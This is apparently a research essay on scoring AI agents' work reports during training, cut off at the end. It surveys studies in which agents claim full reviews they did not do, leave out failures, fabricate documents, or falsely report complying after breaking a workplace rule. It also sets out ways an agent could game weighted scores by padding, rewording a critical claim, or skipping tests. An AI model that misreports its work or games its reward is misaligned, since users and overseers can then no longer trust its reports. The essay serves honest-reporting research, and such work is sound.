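Hallucination was still too common under F1, and the team suspected that low coverage was weakening the incentive to be precise. By then, the reward also included a small bonus for looking up relevant rules and a gate triggered by breaking them. With those two parts unchanged, replacing F1 with the precision-led product cut the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. Intent match rose from 59.1% to 60.5%, and the share of text answers fell from 79.8% to 78.2%.

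The drop in hallucinations fits the explanation, while the other two changes are small enough to be chance. But the product may not account for the whole drop, because the two rewards also used different coverage scores. F1 used the plain coverage score, while Stoianov and colleagues' final reward caps coverage at the judge's score for how well the reply meets the customer's need.

The final reward also needed rules for unusual replies. If the operator's reply contained no verified claims, the score for meeting the customer's need replaced coverage. An honest refusal of an unanswerable request counted as covering at least half of the reference claims, so with perfect precision it could still earn 0.65 from the product. A work report might need a similar rule for a task that turns out to be impossible.

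A reply with no factual claims can't contain a false one and could get full marks for precision, so the team capped the precision of such replies at 0.6. A purely clarifying question with zero coverage could then earn at most 0.18 from the product. Handing the conversation over without a reply earned nothing unless simple checks suggested a handover was appropriate. For work reports, a similar cap would stop "I've finished, let me know if you need anything else" from counting as perfectly precise.

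After further changes to the penalties for breaking rules and for very long outputs, the final model had a hallucination rate of 8.6% and an intent match of 71.5%.

### The trial with real customers

The team first ran a nine-day randomized trial with 19,118 customers. The company's existing bot closed 63.3% of conversations without a human operator. The final model closed 84.4%, and a version of the same base model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 closed 82.2%. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final model's conversations and 3.1% of the imitation model's. They found unsupported factual claims in 0.6% of the final model's answers and 5.0% of the imitation model's.

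In a second trial, with about 17,500 conversations in each arm, the final model closed 80.8% and the existing bot again closed 63.3%. Operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. Closing a conversation doesn't prove the agent solved the problem, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. Customer satisfaction was slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant.

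These results show that training on a reward combining precision and coverage can produce a useful agent. They also suggest that intent match may be a poor guide to usefulness, because the imitation model scored higher on it, at 80.4%, but closed fewer conversations. The drops in intent match in the comparison of rewards may therefore matter less than they seem to.

The first trial included one other trained model, which closed 78.6% of conversations. Its reward used F1, but in place of coverage it combined a score for matching operators' style with one for meeting the customer's need. Because the two rewards differed in several ways, this result can't show whether the product works better than F1 with real customers. Neither trial tested a model trained on precision alone or on F1 with factual coverage.

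## How should a failure missing from the report be penalised?

General coverage gives a failure the same weight as any other fact, so an agent can make up for hiding one by listing more successes. Suppose a task has ten reportable facts, nine successes and one failure. A report that lists the nine successes but omits the failure covers 90% of the facts and scores 0.93 under the precision-led product. A report that includes the failure but omits two successes covers 80% and scores 0.86. Every claim in both reports is true, but training would favour the one that omits the failure.

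An omitted failure therefore needs its own term in the scoring rule, one that extra successes can't offset. The figures below on how often agents hide failures come from agents' reports on their own work. The training experiments used chest X-ray checklists and small reasoning and coding problems.

### How agents leave failures out

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit in every model's context window, and a file counted as read if one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then classified the reports from those incomplete reviews.

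| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it undisclosed | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Grok-4.6 mostly left the failure out, while Opus 5 either disclosed it or made a false claim. Penalising only false claims would do little to change Grok-4.6's reports, and it might train a model like Opus 5 to leave failures out too.

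Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so a reward for finding defects would rank these honest runs last, even though their users knew to look further.

The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Rates in everyday use are probably lower. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though that figure wouldn't include milder omissions.

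Agents also leave failures out of their reports when they could not have succeeded. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, broke tools or removed files in 200 simple tasks and tested eleven models, most of which are now old. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as real in 45% of cases.

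Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, looked at broken rules instead of broken tools. Their agents could fully complete a task only by violating a workplace rule, such as a second signature on a payment. A judge model sorted the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent had broken the rule:

| Final report | Runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely said the agent had complied | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
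| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
| Left it out | 2 |

The sample includes only tasks on which the agent broke the rule when pressed to finish and kept it otherwise, so the proportions may not hold for other violations. In this sample, the reports rarely left out the violation entirely. The most common problem was a false statement, followed by an account that a reader might not recognise as bad news.

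### The penalty

The simplest rule subtracts a penalty for the share of recorded failures that the report leaves out:

score = precision − m × (omitted failures / recorded failures)

The weight m sets the largest possible penalty. If the records contain no failures, the penalty is zero. In the constructed example there are three failures (bug C, the four failing tests and the deleted file), and FAITHFUL is the only report that mentions any of them. With m = 0.3, the scores are:

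| Report | Precision | Failures omitted | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.52 |
| OVERSTATED | 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 0.45 | −1.27 |
| TERSE | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| PADDED | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.65 | −0.25 |

Under precision alone, FAITHFUL tied with TERSE, and PADDED had a positive advantage. The penalty fixes both problems. But it subtracts the same 0.3 from OVERSTATED, TERSE and PADDED, so their order doesn't change and PADDED still scores higher than OVERSTATED.

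### Charging "fixed C" twice

"Fixed C" is a false claim, and it also leaves the reader unaware that bug C remains. The scores in the table above include a penalty for each. This may look like double counting, and a designer could instead waive the omission penalty for any failure the report explicitly denies. The next table shows the scores for OVERSTATED and PADDED under each policy if only their statement about bug C changes.

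| Statement about bug C | OVERSTATED, both charges | OVERSTATED, waived | PADDED, both charges | PADDED, waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed C" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "C is not fixed" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the waiver, OVERSTATED scores almost the same whether it makes a false claim about C or leaves C out, and PADDED scores higher with the false claim. Penalising both the falsehood and the omission makes the truth score highest in each case, followed by silence and then the false claim. The drawback is that if the scorer wrongly concludes that the agent didn't fix C, an accurate "fixed C" is penalised twice, as a falsehood and as an omission, so it is worth double-checking any finding of failure that contradicts the report.

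### When admitting a failure pays

The scorer won't notice every omission, and admitting a failure may lose reward somewhere else. Suppose the records contain one failure. Let d be the probability that the scorer catches the omission, and a the reward that an admission costs elsewhere. Silence costs m × d on average and an admission costs a, so disclosure pays when

m × d > a

If admitting the failure lowers the reward by 0.2 and the scorer catches half of all omissions, the penalty m must exceed 0.4, so the 0.3 in the example would be too low.

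The required m rises if the scorer also makes the opposite mistake and penalises a report that admits the failure. If that happens with probability f, the condition becomes m × (d − f) > a. With f = 0.1, m must exceed 0.5.

Dividing the penalty by the number of failures raises the required m further. With three failures, omitting one lowers the reward by only m/3, so if admitting each failure lowers it by 0.2, m has to exceed 1.2. A fixed penalty per omitted failure would avoid this, but a run with many failures could then lose far more reward than precision can add.

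Under plain precision, truthfully admitting a failure doesn't lower the score, so any penalty for admitting it has to come from another part of the reward. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that one likely source is the grader, which may rate a report that discloses partial work below one that claims completeness. OpenAI's separate reward for confessions avoids much of this penalty.

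The format of the report can also discourage agents from admitting failure. Many of the tasks used by Guo and colleagues demanded an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Dropping that demand cut unreported failures by 22 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested. In slides for the 2026 conference version, they also report giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failures. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Neither test involved training, but both suggest that a report should have a set place for failures.

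Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive a similar condition for one agent that proposes financial trades and another that audits some of its claims. Misreporting gains V if it succeeds and loses L if the audit catches it. Ignoring differences in the cost of writing the two reports, honesty pays when

probability of detection × (V + L) ≥ V

In their model, the agent also loses the gain when the audit catches it. If a scorer likewise took back the 0.2 that the agent saved by staying silent, m would only have to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.4.

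A single m can't suit every failure, because d, the chance that the scorer detects the failure, varies. If admitting a failure lowers the reward by 0.2, m has to exceed about 0.22 to favour reporting a deleted file that the scorer detects 90% of the time, and 2 for a brief timeout that it detects 10% of the time. With any m in between, the agent learns to report the failures that the scorer usually catches and hide the rest. Building a better list of failures is safer than raising m to 2, which would attach a very large penalty to every other omission and every mistake by the scorer.

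*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026), an economics paper, offers some guidance on which reports to check when there aren't enough resources to check them all carefully. It starts from the US liver transplant system, where hospitals promptly report test results that raise a patient's priority and delay those that lower it. The authority can't tell a missing result from a withheld one. In the paper's model, the authority should often ask for more evidence after a report that favours the outcome the agent wants. For work reports, that means checking "all done" more closely than "I couldn't fix C". The model doesn't allow fines, so it supports checking favourable reports more closely but doesn't support any particular rate of checking.

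### Assuming the worst about silence

Economists have long studied what happens when someone can withhold information but not falsify it. Suppose four agents have 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures, and each can either prove its number or stay silent. A reader who knows nothing about a silent agent assumes the average, 1.5 failures, so the agents with 0 and 1 do better by disclosing. The average among those still silent is now 2.5, so the agent with 2 failures discloses as well. Only the agent with 3 is still silent, so the reader can infer its number.

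This is called unraveling, and the classic accounts are Sanford Grossman's and Paul Milgrom's, both from 1981. If unraveling happened with work reports, the reward would not need a penalty for omissions, because sceptical readers would already penalise them. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes the conditions for unraveling as costless disclosure and a reader who knows that the sender has the information.

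Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s that disclosure costs can prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a small cost isn't enough, because full disclosure can survive unless the cost leaves some senders worse off than if readers assumed the worst about them. Similarly, in the condition for m, a matters only if it exceeds the expected penalty for silence.

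Ronald Dye identified the other problem in 1985, which is that silence could mean ignorance if the reader isn't sure the sender knows anything. A report that doesn't mention tests may come from an agent that saw them fail or from one that never ran them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same problem when a sender can't prove that it has no evidence. A scorer can often tell which happened from the agent's log, but a user who reads only the report can't.

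Unraveling also needs a reader who responds to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers with only a few possible actions. Suppose a developer will merge the code if the expected number of failures is below one. Agents with no failures and agents with one can both report "at most one". If the two kinds are equally common, the expected number is one half, so the developer merges in both cases. An agent with no failures gains nothing by reporting the exact number, so the other agent's single failure stays hidden.

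If the user asked for a test run and the report doesn't give a result, a sceptical scorer can still treat the omission as an undisclosed failure unless the records show a pass. A report that says "I didn't run the tests" should count as full disclosure, because otherwise the rule would punish an agent that has no result to hide.

The scorer needs an explicit instruction about how to treat omissions, because models interpret them very differently. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models checklists describing X-rays and asked whether the checklists supported statements such as "no pleural effusion". When the checklist didn't mention the condition and the patient's report said it was absent, Gemma-3-4B accepted the statement 1% of the time and Phi-4-mini accepted it 97% of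 the time.

### What training with a penalty does

Vosoughi and colleagues also trained a model with a very similar penalty. The model filled in a checklist of 12 possible findings from an X-ray and earned a reward when a second model, reading only the checklist, correctly judged a sentence about the image. In three initial runs, the trained models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings. The team then repeated the runs, subtracting 0.25 times the share of findings left out from the reward. All three models listed all 12 findings on every checklist in the validation set.

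The checklists became complete, but the team detected no improvement in how well they distinguished one image from another. One model also reported more problems that weren't there. When the patient's report denied a finding, the model marked it as present 46% of the time, compared with 28% in the matching run without the penalty. The other two models marked fewer findings as present than before. The penalty applied to every unmentioned finding, present or absent, so a model could avoid it by writing "absent" for all twelve findings. A penalty only for omitted failures would push models harder toward reporting problems.

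If the reward has no term for disclosure, how often a model admits its failures after training is largely a matter of chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The starting model already admitted many of its failures. After training, the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90% across runs, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%.

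Rewarding admissions directly can help, but only while the model still makes some. In coding experiments by Feng and colleagues, a model that had stopped reporting failures didn't start again when accurate reports earned a reward. The omission penalty has the same limitation. If every attempt in a group hides all its failures, each loses m, so the advantages don't change. Training should therefore start from a model that sometimes admits failure, which may require a supervised warm-up on honest reports.

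A penalty for drifting from the starting model can help preserve its habit of disclosing failures. Feng and colleagues applied this penalty only to failed attempts and did not reward disclosure. In 19 pairs of runs with a larger model, silent endings fell from 21% of failures to 2%, and false claims of success fell from 27% to 14%. With the smaller model, the penalty made disclosure more consistent but lowered accuracy on the puzzles by about 6 points.

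### Which failures to count

An agent that loses reward for each omitted failure may start listing every mistyped command. The scorer can discourage this with a materiality threshold, penalising only the omission of failures that could change what the reader does next. The agent could then leave out a wrong file path it corrected a second later, but it would still lose reward for omitting a deleted file or a test that failed twice and then passed for no clear reason, since that test may fail again.

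The threshold also stops trivial errors from diluting the penalty. If the scorer lists 27 trivial errors alongside the three serious failures in the example, an agent that hides all three serious ones but admits the rest loses only 0.03, and its reader has to get through 27 trivial admissions. Once trivial errors are off the list, mentioning them no longer reduces the penalty, and a relevance filter can treat them as filler.

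An agent may not notice every failure. For example, it may not know that it deleted the configuration file. As with the formatting error in the Biome case, an unnoticed failure belongs on the list only if the agent could have found it.

### Invented failures and avoided checks

A high m can reward an agent for reporting failures that may not have happened. Suppose a report contains eight true claims, and the agent thinks there is a probability r that something else went wrong. If the agent leaves out the possible failure, its expected score is 1 − m × r. If it states the failure as fact and is wrong, precision drops to 8/9. With m = 0.3, stating the failure gives a higher expected score whenever r exceeds about 27%, and with m = 1 the threshold is only 10%.

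Some models already admit to faults readily. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations. It confessed to each on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of those confessions may be partly true, since most language models sometimes invent a citation. But a scorer should check reported failures against the records, as it does reported successes, and give full credit for "this may have failed" when the evidence is unclear.

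An agent can also avoid the penalty by never creating a record of failure. If admitting a failed test lowers the reward by 0.2 and the tests fail half the time, running them lowers the reward by 0.1 on average, while skipping them doesn't lower it at all. The list should therefore include any check that the user requested and the agent didn't run. In economics, *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which senders reveal everything they have chosen to learn, but this doesn't solve the problem because a user also needs to know about the tests that an agent chose not to run.

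At the extreme, an agent can avoid failure by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties in agent training, found that a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero in every run. The omission penalty should therefore always accompany a reward for the work itself.

### Vague admissions

If "some issues may remain" counts as disclosing all three failures in the example, an agent can escape the whole penalty by ending every report with that sentence. A statement that would fit just as well in a report on a flawless run should earn no credit. "Some tests fail" could earn half credit, and "four tests fail" should earn full credit.

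The 49 reports in *Unfinished-Bench* that described an action without calling it a violation are harder to score. An agent shouldn't have to use the word "violation". A reader can see what went wrong from "I released the payment with one of the two required signatures", so that sentence should count as reporting the failure, even if the agent goes on to defend the decision. The scorer can check the defence as a separate claim.

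In one run, an agent released a payment that lacked a signature, using an exception meant only for payments the bank had returned. It reported, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation." A reader would learn how the agent had paid but not that a signature was missing, so the sentence shouldn't count as disclosure. "As per the documentation" is also false, and the scorer should penalise that separately.

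## How can critical claims count for more than trivial ones?

An agent's report that contains false claims usually has only a few, and they often concern whether the work succeeded. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 162 coding reports (37% of the sample), of which 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained more. In a separate set of 339 claims that users disputed, 69.3% overstated task success, for example by calling unfinished work complete, and 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count or a test result. Users probably dispute the claims they rely on, so overstated success may be less common among errors that nobody noticed.

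Advani counted how often agents announced success after failing. In tau2-bench, they did so in 45% of 393 failed airline runs, 47% of 895 failed retail runs and 3% of 442 failed telecom runs. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but Advani had data from only one such domain. Across all 9,876 tau2-bench runs, including successful ones, agents falsely announced success in about 6%. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, coding agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail". They recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs, a total that excludes runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always record success.

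In a report of twenty claims, a false "done" lowers plain precision by only 0.05, the same as a wrong line count. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", when the health check had tested an older version and the new one hadn't started. In the to-do session, the agent just got a total wrong. Precision penalizes both errors equally, although the first might lead a team to stop watching its servers. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on.

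A scoring rule can do the same by weighting claims differently. The figures above come from agents' accounts of their own work, but the experiments on weighting used factual writing and customer support.

### Weighted precision

weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

Suppose a claim about any of the five reportable facts has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1. OVERSTATED then has a total weight of 35, of which 24 is supported (10 each for bugs A and B, and 4 for its other true claims). PADDED has a total weight of 47, of which 37 is supported.

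| Report | Plain precision | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OVERSTATED | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| TERSE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PADDED | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Weighting makes padding less effective but doesn't stop it. If the four reports form one group, weighting changes PADDED's advantage from +0.24 to −0.59, so training no longer reinforces it. But PADDED still beats OVERSTATED, and TERSE still ties with FAITHFUL. To raise OVERSTATED's score to 0.90, the agent would have to add 12 trivial true claims under plain precision and 75 under weighted precision.

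Larger weights won't help much. OVERSTATED and PADDED each contain three critical claims, two of which are true, so neither score can fall below 0.67 however high the weight.

Weights also don't change how confident the agent has to be before adding a claim. Under weighted precision, as under plain precision, a claim is worth adding if its chance of being supported is higher than the report's current score. If the rule adds up values instead, a claim with weight w and probability p of being supported is worth w × [p − k(1 − p)], where k is the penalty for an unsupported claim relative to the reward for a supported one. The break-even point is still k/(1 + k), because giving "all tests pass" a weight of 10 multiplies the gain and the loss equally. To make the agent surer of critical claims than of trivial ones, the designer has to raise k for the critical claims alone. Raising it from 4 to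 19, for example, moves their break-even point from 80% to 95%.

The example also shows how easily a designer can weight the wrong things. The claim "will hold up in production" matches none of the reportable facts, so it has a weight of 1, yet a developer might well deploy the code because of it. A weight of 10 would bring OVERSTATED down to 0.55.

### Gates and strict priority

A gate can penalize a critical falsehood much more than a trivial one. For example, it could multiply the whole reward by 0.2 if the records contradict any critical claim. Unlike a rule that voids the reward for any falsehood, this gate would barely lower the reward for a report whose only error is a wrong line count.

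Strict priority goes further by ranking every report without a critical falsehood above every report with one. The rest of the score only orders reports within those two groups. If the rest of the score runs from 0 to 1, adding 1 for each report without a critical falsehood produces this ranking.

Neither device helps with silence, so the table below first multiplies weighted precision by the coverage factor from the precision-led product, 0.3 + 0.7c.

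| Report | Weights and coverage | With a gate of 0.2 | With strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| OVERSTATED | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| TERSE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| PADDED | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

With weights and coverage alone, TERSE ranks last. The gate and strict priority both rank it above the two reports that falsely claim a fix, as most readers probably would.

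They also discourage guessing. In the earlier example of a report that covers four of the five reportable facts, guessing the fifth raised the expected reward under the unweighted product if the guess had more than a 41% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 53% with weights, 84% with weights and the gate, and 89% with weights and strict priority. The gate alone raises it to 83%, so nearly all the deterrence comes from the gate.

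The drawback is that a mistake by the checker does more damage. If it wrongly rejects FAITHFUL's claim that bug A is fixed, FAITHFUL's score under weights and coverage drops from 1.00 to about 0.81, still far ahead of TERSE. With the gate it drops to 0.16, and TERSE wins. Strict priority also puts TERSE ahead. At FaithDetector's error rate of 2%, the checker would wrongly reject at least one of FAITHFUL's five critical claims in about 10% of cases, if the errors were independent. Adding ordinary detail to the report wouldn't raise that figure, though it would if every claim could void the reward. A scorer can also check the critical claims twice, since there are only a few.

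FaithDetector makes the opposite mistake more often, missing about 13% of unfaithful claims. If it missed "fixed C", that claim would avoid the gate and earn ten points as a supported claim, raising OVERSTATED's weighted precision to 0.97.

If every attempt in a group contains a critical falsehood, the gate scales all the rewards equally, so PADDED still beats OVERSTATED. Applying the gate once per critical falsehood would help a little. A report with two critical falsehoods would keep 4% of its reward and a report with one would keep 20%, so the agent would gain from correcting either one.

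A gate seems best for the few kinds of claim that a checker can settle reliably, such as whether the tests passed or which branch received the changes. Weights are safer for important claims that are harder to judge. Strict priority needs a checker that rarely errs on critical claims.

### Asking a judge what matters

All of these rules require deciding which claims are critical, and the easiest method is to ask a language model. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a question and the list of claims from an answer. They had it rank the claims by importance to the question and label each one vital, okay or less important. They told it to ignore whether a claim was true, since a wrong answer to the question is still the most important thing in the text. Their VITAL metrics count only the vital claims or record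 whether any vital claim lacks support.

VITALERRORS, built to test the metrics, draws on 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a normal answer, a version that omits the most important piece of information, and a version that falsifies it. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the second version drops the sentence that names the Apache and the third says Sioux, while the rest of the paragraph stays the same.

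The table gives the results for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Normal | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts from sources covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the vital version by 24, which is strong evidence that an unweighted average can hide the most important error. The contrast was much weaker on open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, where the scores dropped by 5 and 7 points. The judge labelled 39% of the claims in normal answers to those questions as vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions, so the label was less selective. Work reports are probably closer to the single-answer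 questions, because the user has asked for particular things.

Removing the key fact hardly changed either precision score. Only the measure based on facts from sources detected the loss. TERSE can tie with FAITHFUL for the same reason: precision scores barely respond to missing facts.

An unsupported vital claim appeared in 45% of normal answers, which is a worrying rate for anyone planning to use such labels in a gate. Some of those answers probably did contain real errors, but a gate of 0.2 on that test would have cut the reward for nearly half of the unaltered answers.

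A judge's labels also depend on what else the text contains. In the normal answer to a question about who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the two claims naming the writers were vital, and the song's release in 1987 was less important. Without the writers' names, no claim was vital, and the release date moved up to okay. If a judge ranks the claims in a work report this way, "I edited three files" could become important just because TERSE contains no other claims.

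Labels still have to be converted into numerical weights. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the first claim in the ranking to the last, but left them out of their main metrics because using them means assuming that every claim matters strictly more than the next. They don't settle how to choose the values, but suggest that the choice depends on users' preferences and the type of question.

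### Counting mentions and rating facts

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weighted each fact by how many models mentioned it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answered the question, and the method split their answers into claims and merged the duplicates. A fact got a weight of 4 if all three models mentioned it, 3 if two did, and 2 if only one did. The weights applied to both precision and recall, which were combined into a weighted F1.

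The weighted F1 correlated at 0.701 with two human reviewers' ratings on 50 questions. The p-value of 0.036 suggests that this correlation uses only nine data points, one for each model tested. Ning and colleagues don't report the correlation for an unweighted F1, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped.

A two-to-one range of weights would make little difference to the example. If each claim about a reportable fact had a weight of 4 and every other claim had a weight of 2, PADDED would still have a weighted precision of 0.91.

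Counting mentions would also be risky for work reports. If three models wrote reports from the same log and all left out the deleted configuration file, that file would get no weight, while the list of edited files, which every report mentions, would get the maximum. The method measures what models usually say, which the reward is partly meant to change.

The importance ratings that Jafari and colleagues gave to the facts in their sources combine two scales. Each fact gets a score from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and another for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights on the two parts. Recall then becomes:

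weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts

A fact that scores 1 on both scales has no importance and drops out of the list, which removes trivia without a separate filter. The judge rates the facts without seeing the answer, so the answer can't influence the ratings.

Relevance and salience worked better together than separately. Ranking facts by relevance alone was often worse at matching the single fact that models were most likely to cover, and ranking by salience alone was worse than the combination on the full list. For a coding task, using relevance alone could be a serious mistake. The user asked about three bugs and never mentioned the configuration file, so a judge might give its deletion a 2 for relevance. A prompt for work reports should instead tell the judge to consider what the reader would do differently after learning the fact.

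Jafari and colleagues also found that models cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the full set. Agents may do the reverse in work reports, since the most important fact is often a failure.

### Learning weights from expert reviewers

The best evidence that weights help in training comes from the customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. At first, a judge scored each reply's overall compliance with the company's rules as g, and a gate multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g. Adding that gate to an earlier version of the reward had already cut the hallucination rate from 26.7% to 17.2%. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the rate counts broken rules as well as unsupported statements.

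The team then replaced the general score with specific checks, in four steps:

1. Professional support-quality assessors read 674 of the agent's answers and wrote comments on what was wrong. They noted, for example, that the agent had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, or hadn't said when a bonus would arrive.
2. The team grouped the comments by type of error, discarded matters of taste such as the wording of greetings, and turned the rest into 14 yes-or-no checks.
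3. It kept a check only if the trained agent failed it in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than human operators did. Ten checks survived.
4. It gave each one a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 by hand, considering how common the error was, how far the agent lagged behind the operators, how consistently the error recurred, and whether it went with answers that people had found unacceptable. Breaking a mandatory rule or disclosing restricted information got 0.5.

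The severity v is the sum of the failed checks' weights and a smaller penalty for missing what the customer wanted, capped at 1. The new gate multiplies the reward by 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v). A reply that fails one check of weight 0.1 keeps 94% of its reward, one that fails a check of weight 0.5 keeps 70%, and one that fails two of weight 0.5 keeps 40%.

With the rest of the reward unchanged, the new gate reduced the hallucination rate from 12.3% to 8.1%. Intent match rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the share of text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%. Accuracy and helpfulness don't usually improve together. They probably did here because several of the checks, and the penalty for missing the customer's intent, concern helpfulness. Stoianov and colleagues measured only the combined effect, not the contribution of each weight, so ten equally weighted checks might have done as well.

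The same procedure would suit work reports. Developers could comment on a few hundred of them, and the comments would probably lead to checks such as "says the tests pass after running only some of them" or "doesn't say where the changes went". But the 5% threshold would be dangerous because it would exclude rare, severe errors. If an agent falsely reported a successful backup once in a thousand tasks, the error would never reach the threshold, even though claims of that kind most need a high weight. Someone has to add checks for these errors by thinking about the possible damage. The list also needs updating as models change, because it describes the faults of the model whose reports the reviewers read.

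### How an agent can game the weights

Weights give an agent new ways to raise its score without reporting any better. Splitting "fixed A" into three true statements raises OVERSTATED's plain precision by 0.05. It raises weighted precision about twice as much, from 0.69 to 0.80, because each extra statement carries a weight of 10.

The agent can also word a critical claim as a minor detail. Instead of "fixed C", it could write that it "removed a workaround that C no longer needs". A reader would still conclude that C is fixed. If the judge treats this as a remark about cleanup and gives it a weight of 1, OVERSTATED's weighted precision rises to 0.92, and the gate never applies.

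Leaving the claim out gives an even higher score. Without the claim "fixed C", OVERSTATED scores 0.96 and PADDED scores 1.00, so the rule also needs a penalty for omitted failures.

All three tricks work because the weights belong to the report's own claims, which the agent chooses. If they belong to the list of reportable facts instead, the total is fixed before the scorer reads a word of the report:

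score = (weight of facts stated correctly − weight of facts stated falsely) / total weight of the list

With equal weights, FAITHFUL scores 1, OVERSTATED and PADDED both score 0.2, and TERSE scores 0. PADDED's trivial claims now add nothing to its score, and neither would splitting "fixed A" into several claims. It is also harder to gain by rewording, because the score depends on what the report would lead a reader to believe about bug C, wherever the answer appears. Saying nothing about C would raise OVERSTATED to 0.4, but admitting that C isn't fixed would raise it to 0.6. If the designer wants TERSE to rank above OVERSTATED, tripling the penalty for falsehoods would lower OVERSTATED to −0.2.

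Fixed weights also reduce noise in group-relative training. A judge that sets weights separately for each report might give "all tests pass" a weight of 10 in one attempt and 5 in the next, and training would treat the resulting difference in reward as a difference in quality.

The designer can use the request to set most of the weights before the agent starts work. The list can't include an unexpected file deletion that early, but a standing rule can give any unrequested data loss a high weight, and the scorer can add the deletion from the records after the agent finishes.

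A claim outside the fixed list, such as "Will hold up in production", wouldn't affect the score above at all. The rule therefore still needs a smaller term for the accuracy of all other claims, and probably a gate for any false assurance that the work is safe to use. Both have to be scored from the report's own claims, which leaves the agent some room to hide a falsehood in its wording.

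## How should the report score be combined with the reward for the task?

A designer can multiply the task reward and the report score, add them, or keep them separate so that each trains a different part of the agent's output. Of the experiments below, only OpenAI's trained a model to admit its own misconduct. The others used maths problems, tool calls, customer support and the analysis of agents' mistakes. They are relevant to work reports only because the arithmetic of combining rewards is the same.

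Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Two succeed and earn a task reward of 1, and two fail and earn 0. Both successes and one of the failures come with accurate reports, which score 1. The other failure has a report like OVERSTATED, which scores 0.435 under the precision-led product. The "Added" column is the task reward plus half the report score. The figures in brackets give the distance from the group's mean.

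| Attempt | Multiplied | Added | Report score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, accurate report (two attempts) | 1.00 (+0.50) | 1.50 (+0.57) | 1.00 (+0.14) |
| Failure, accurate report | 0 (−0.50) | 0.50 (−0.43) | 1.00 (+0.14) |
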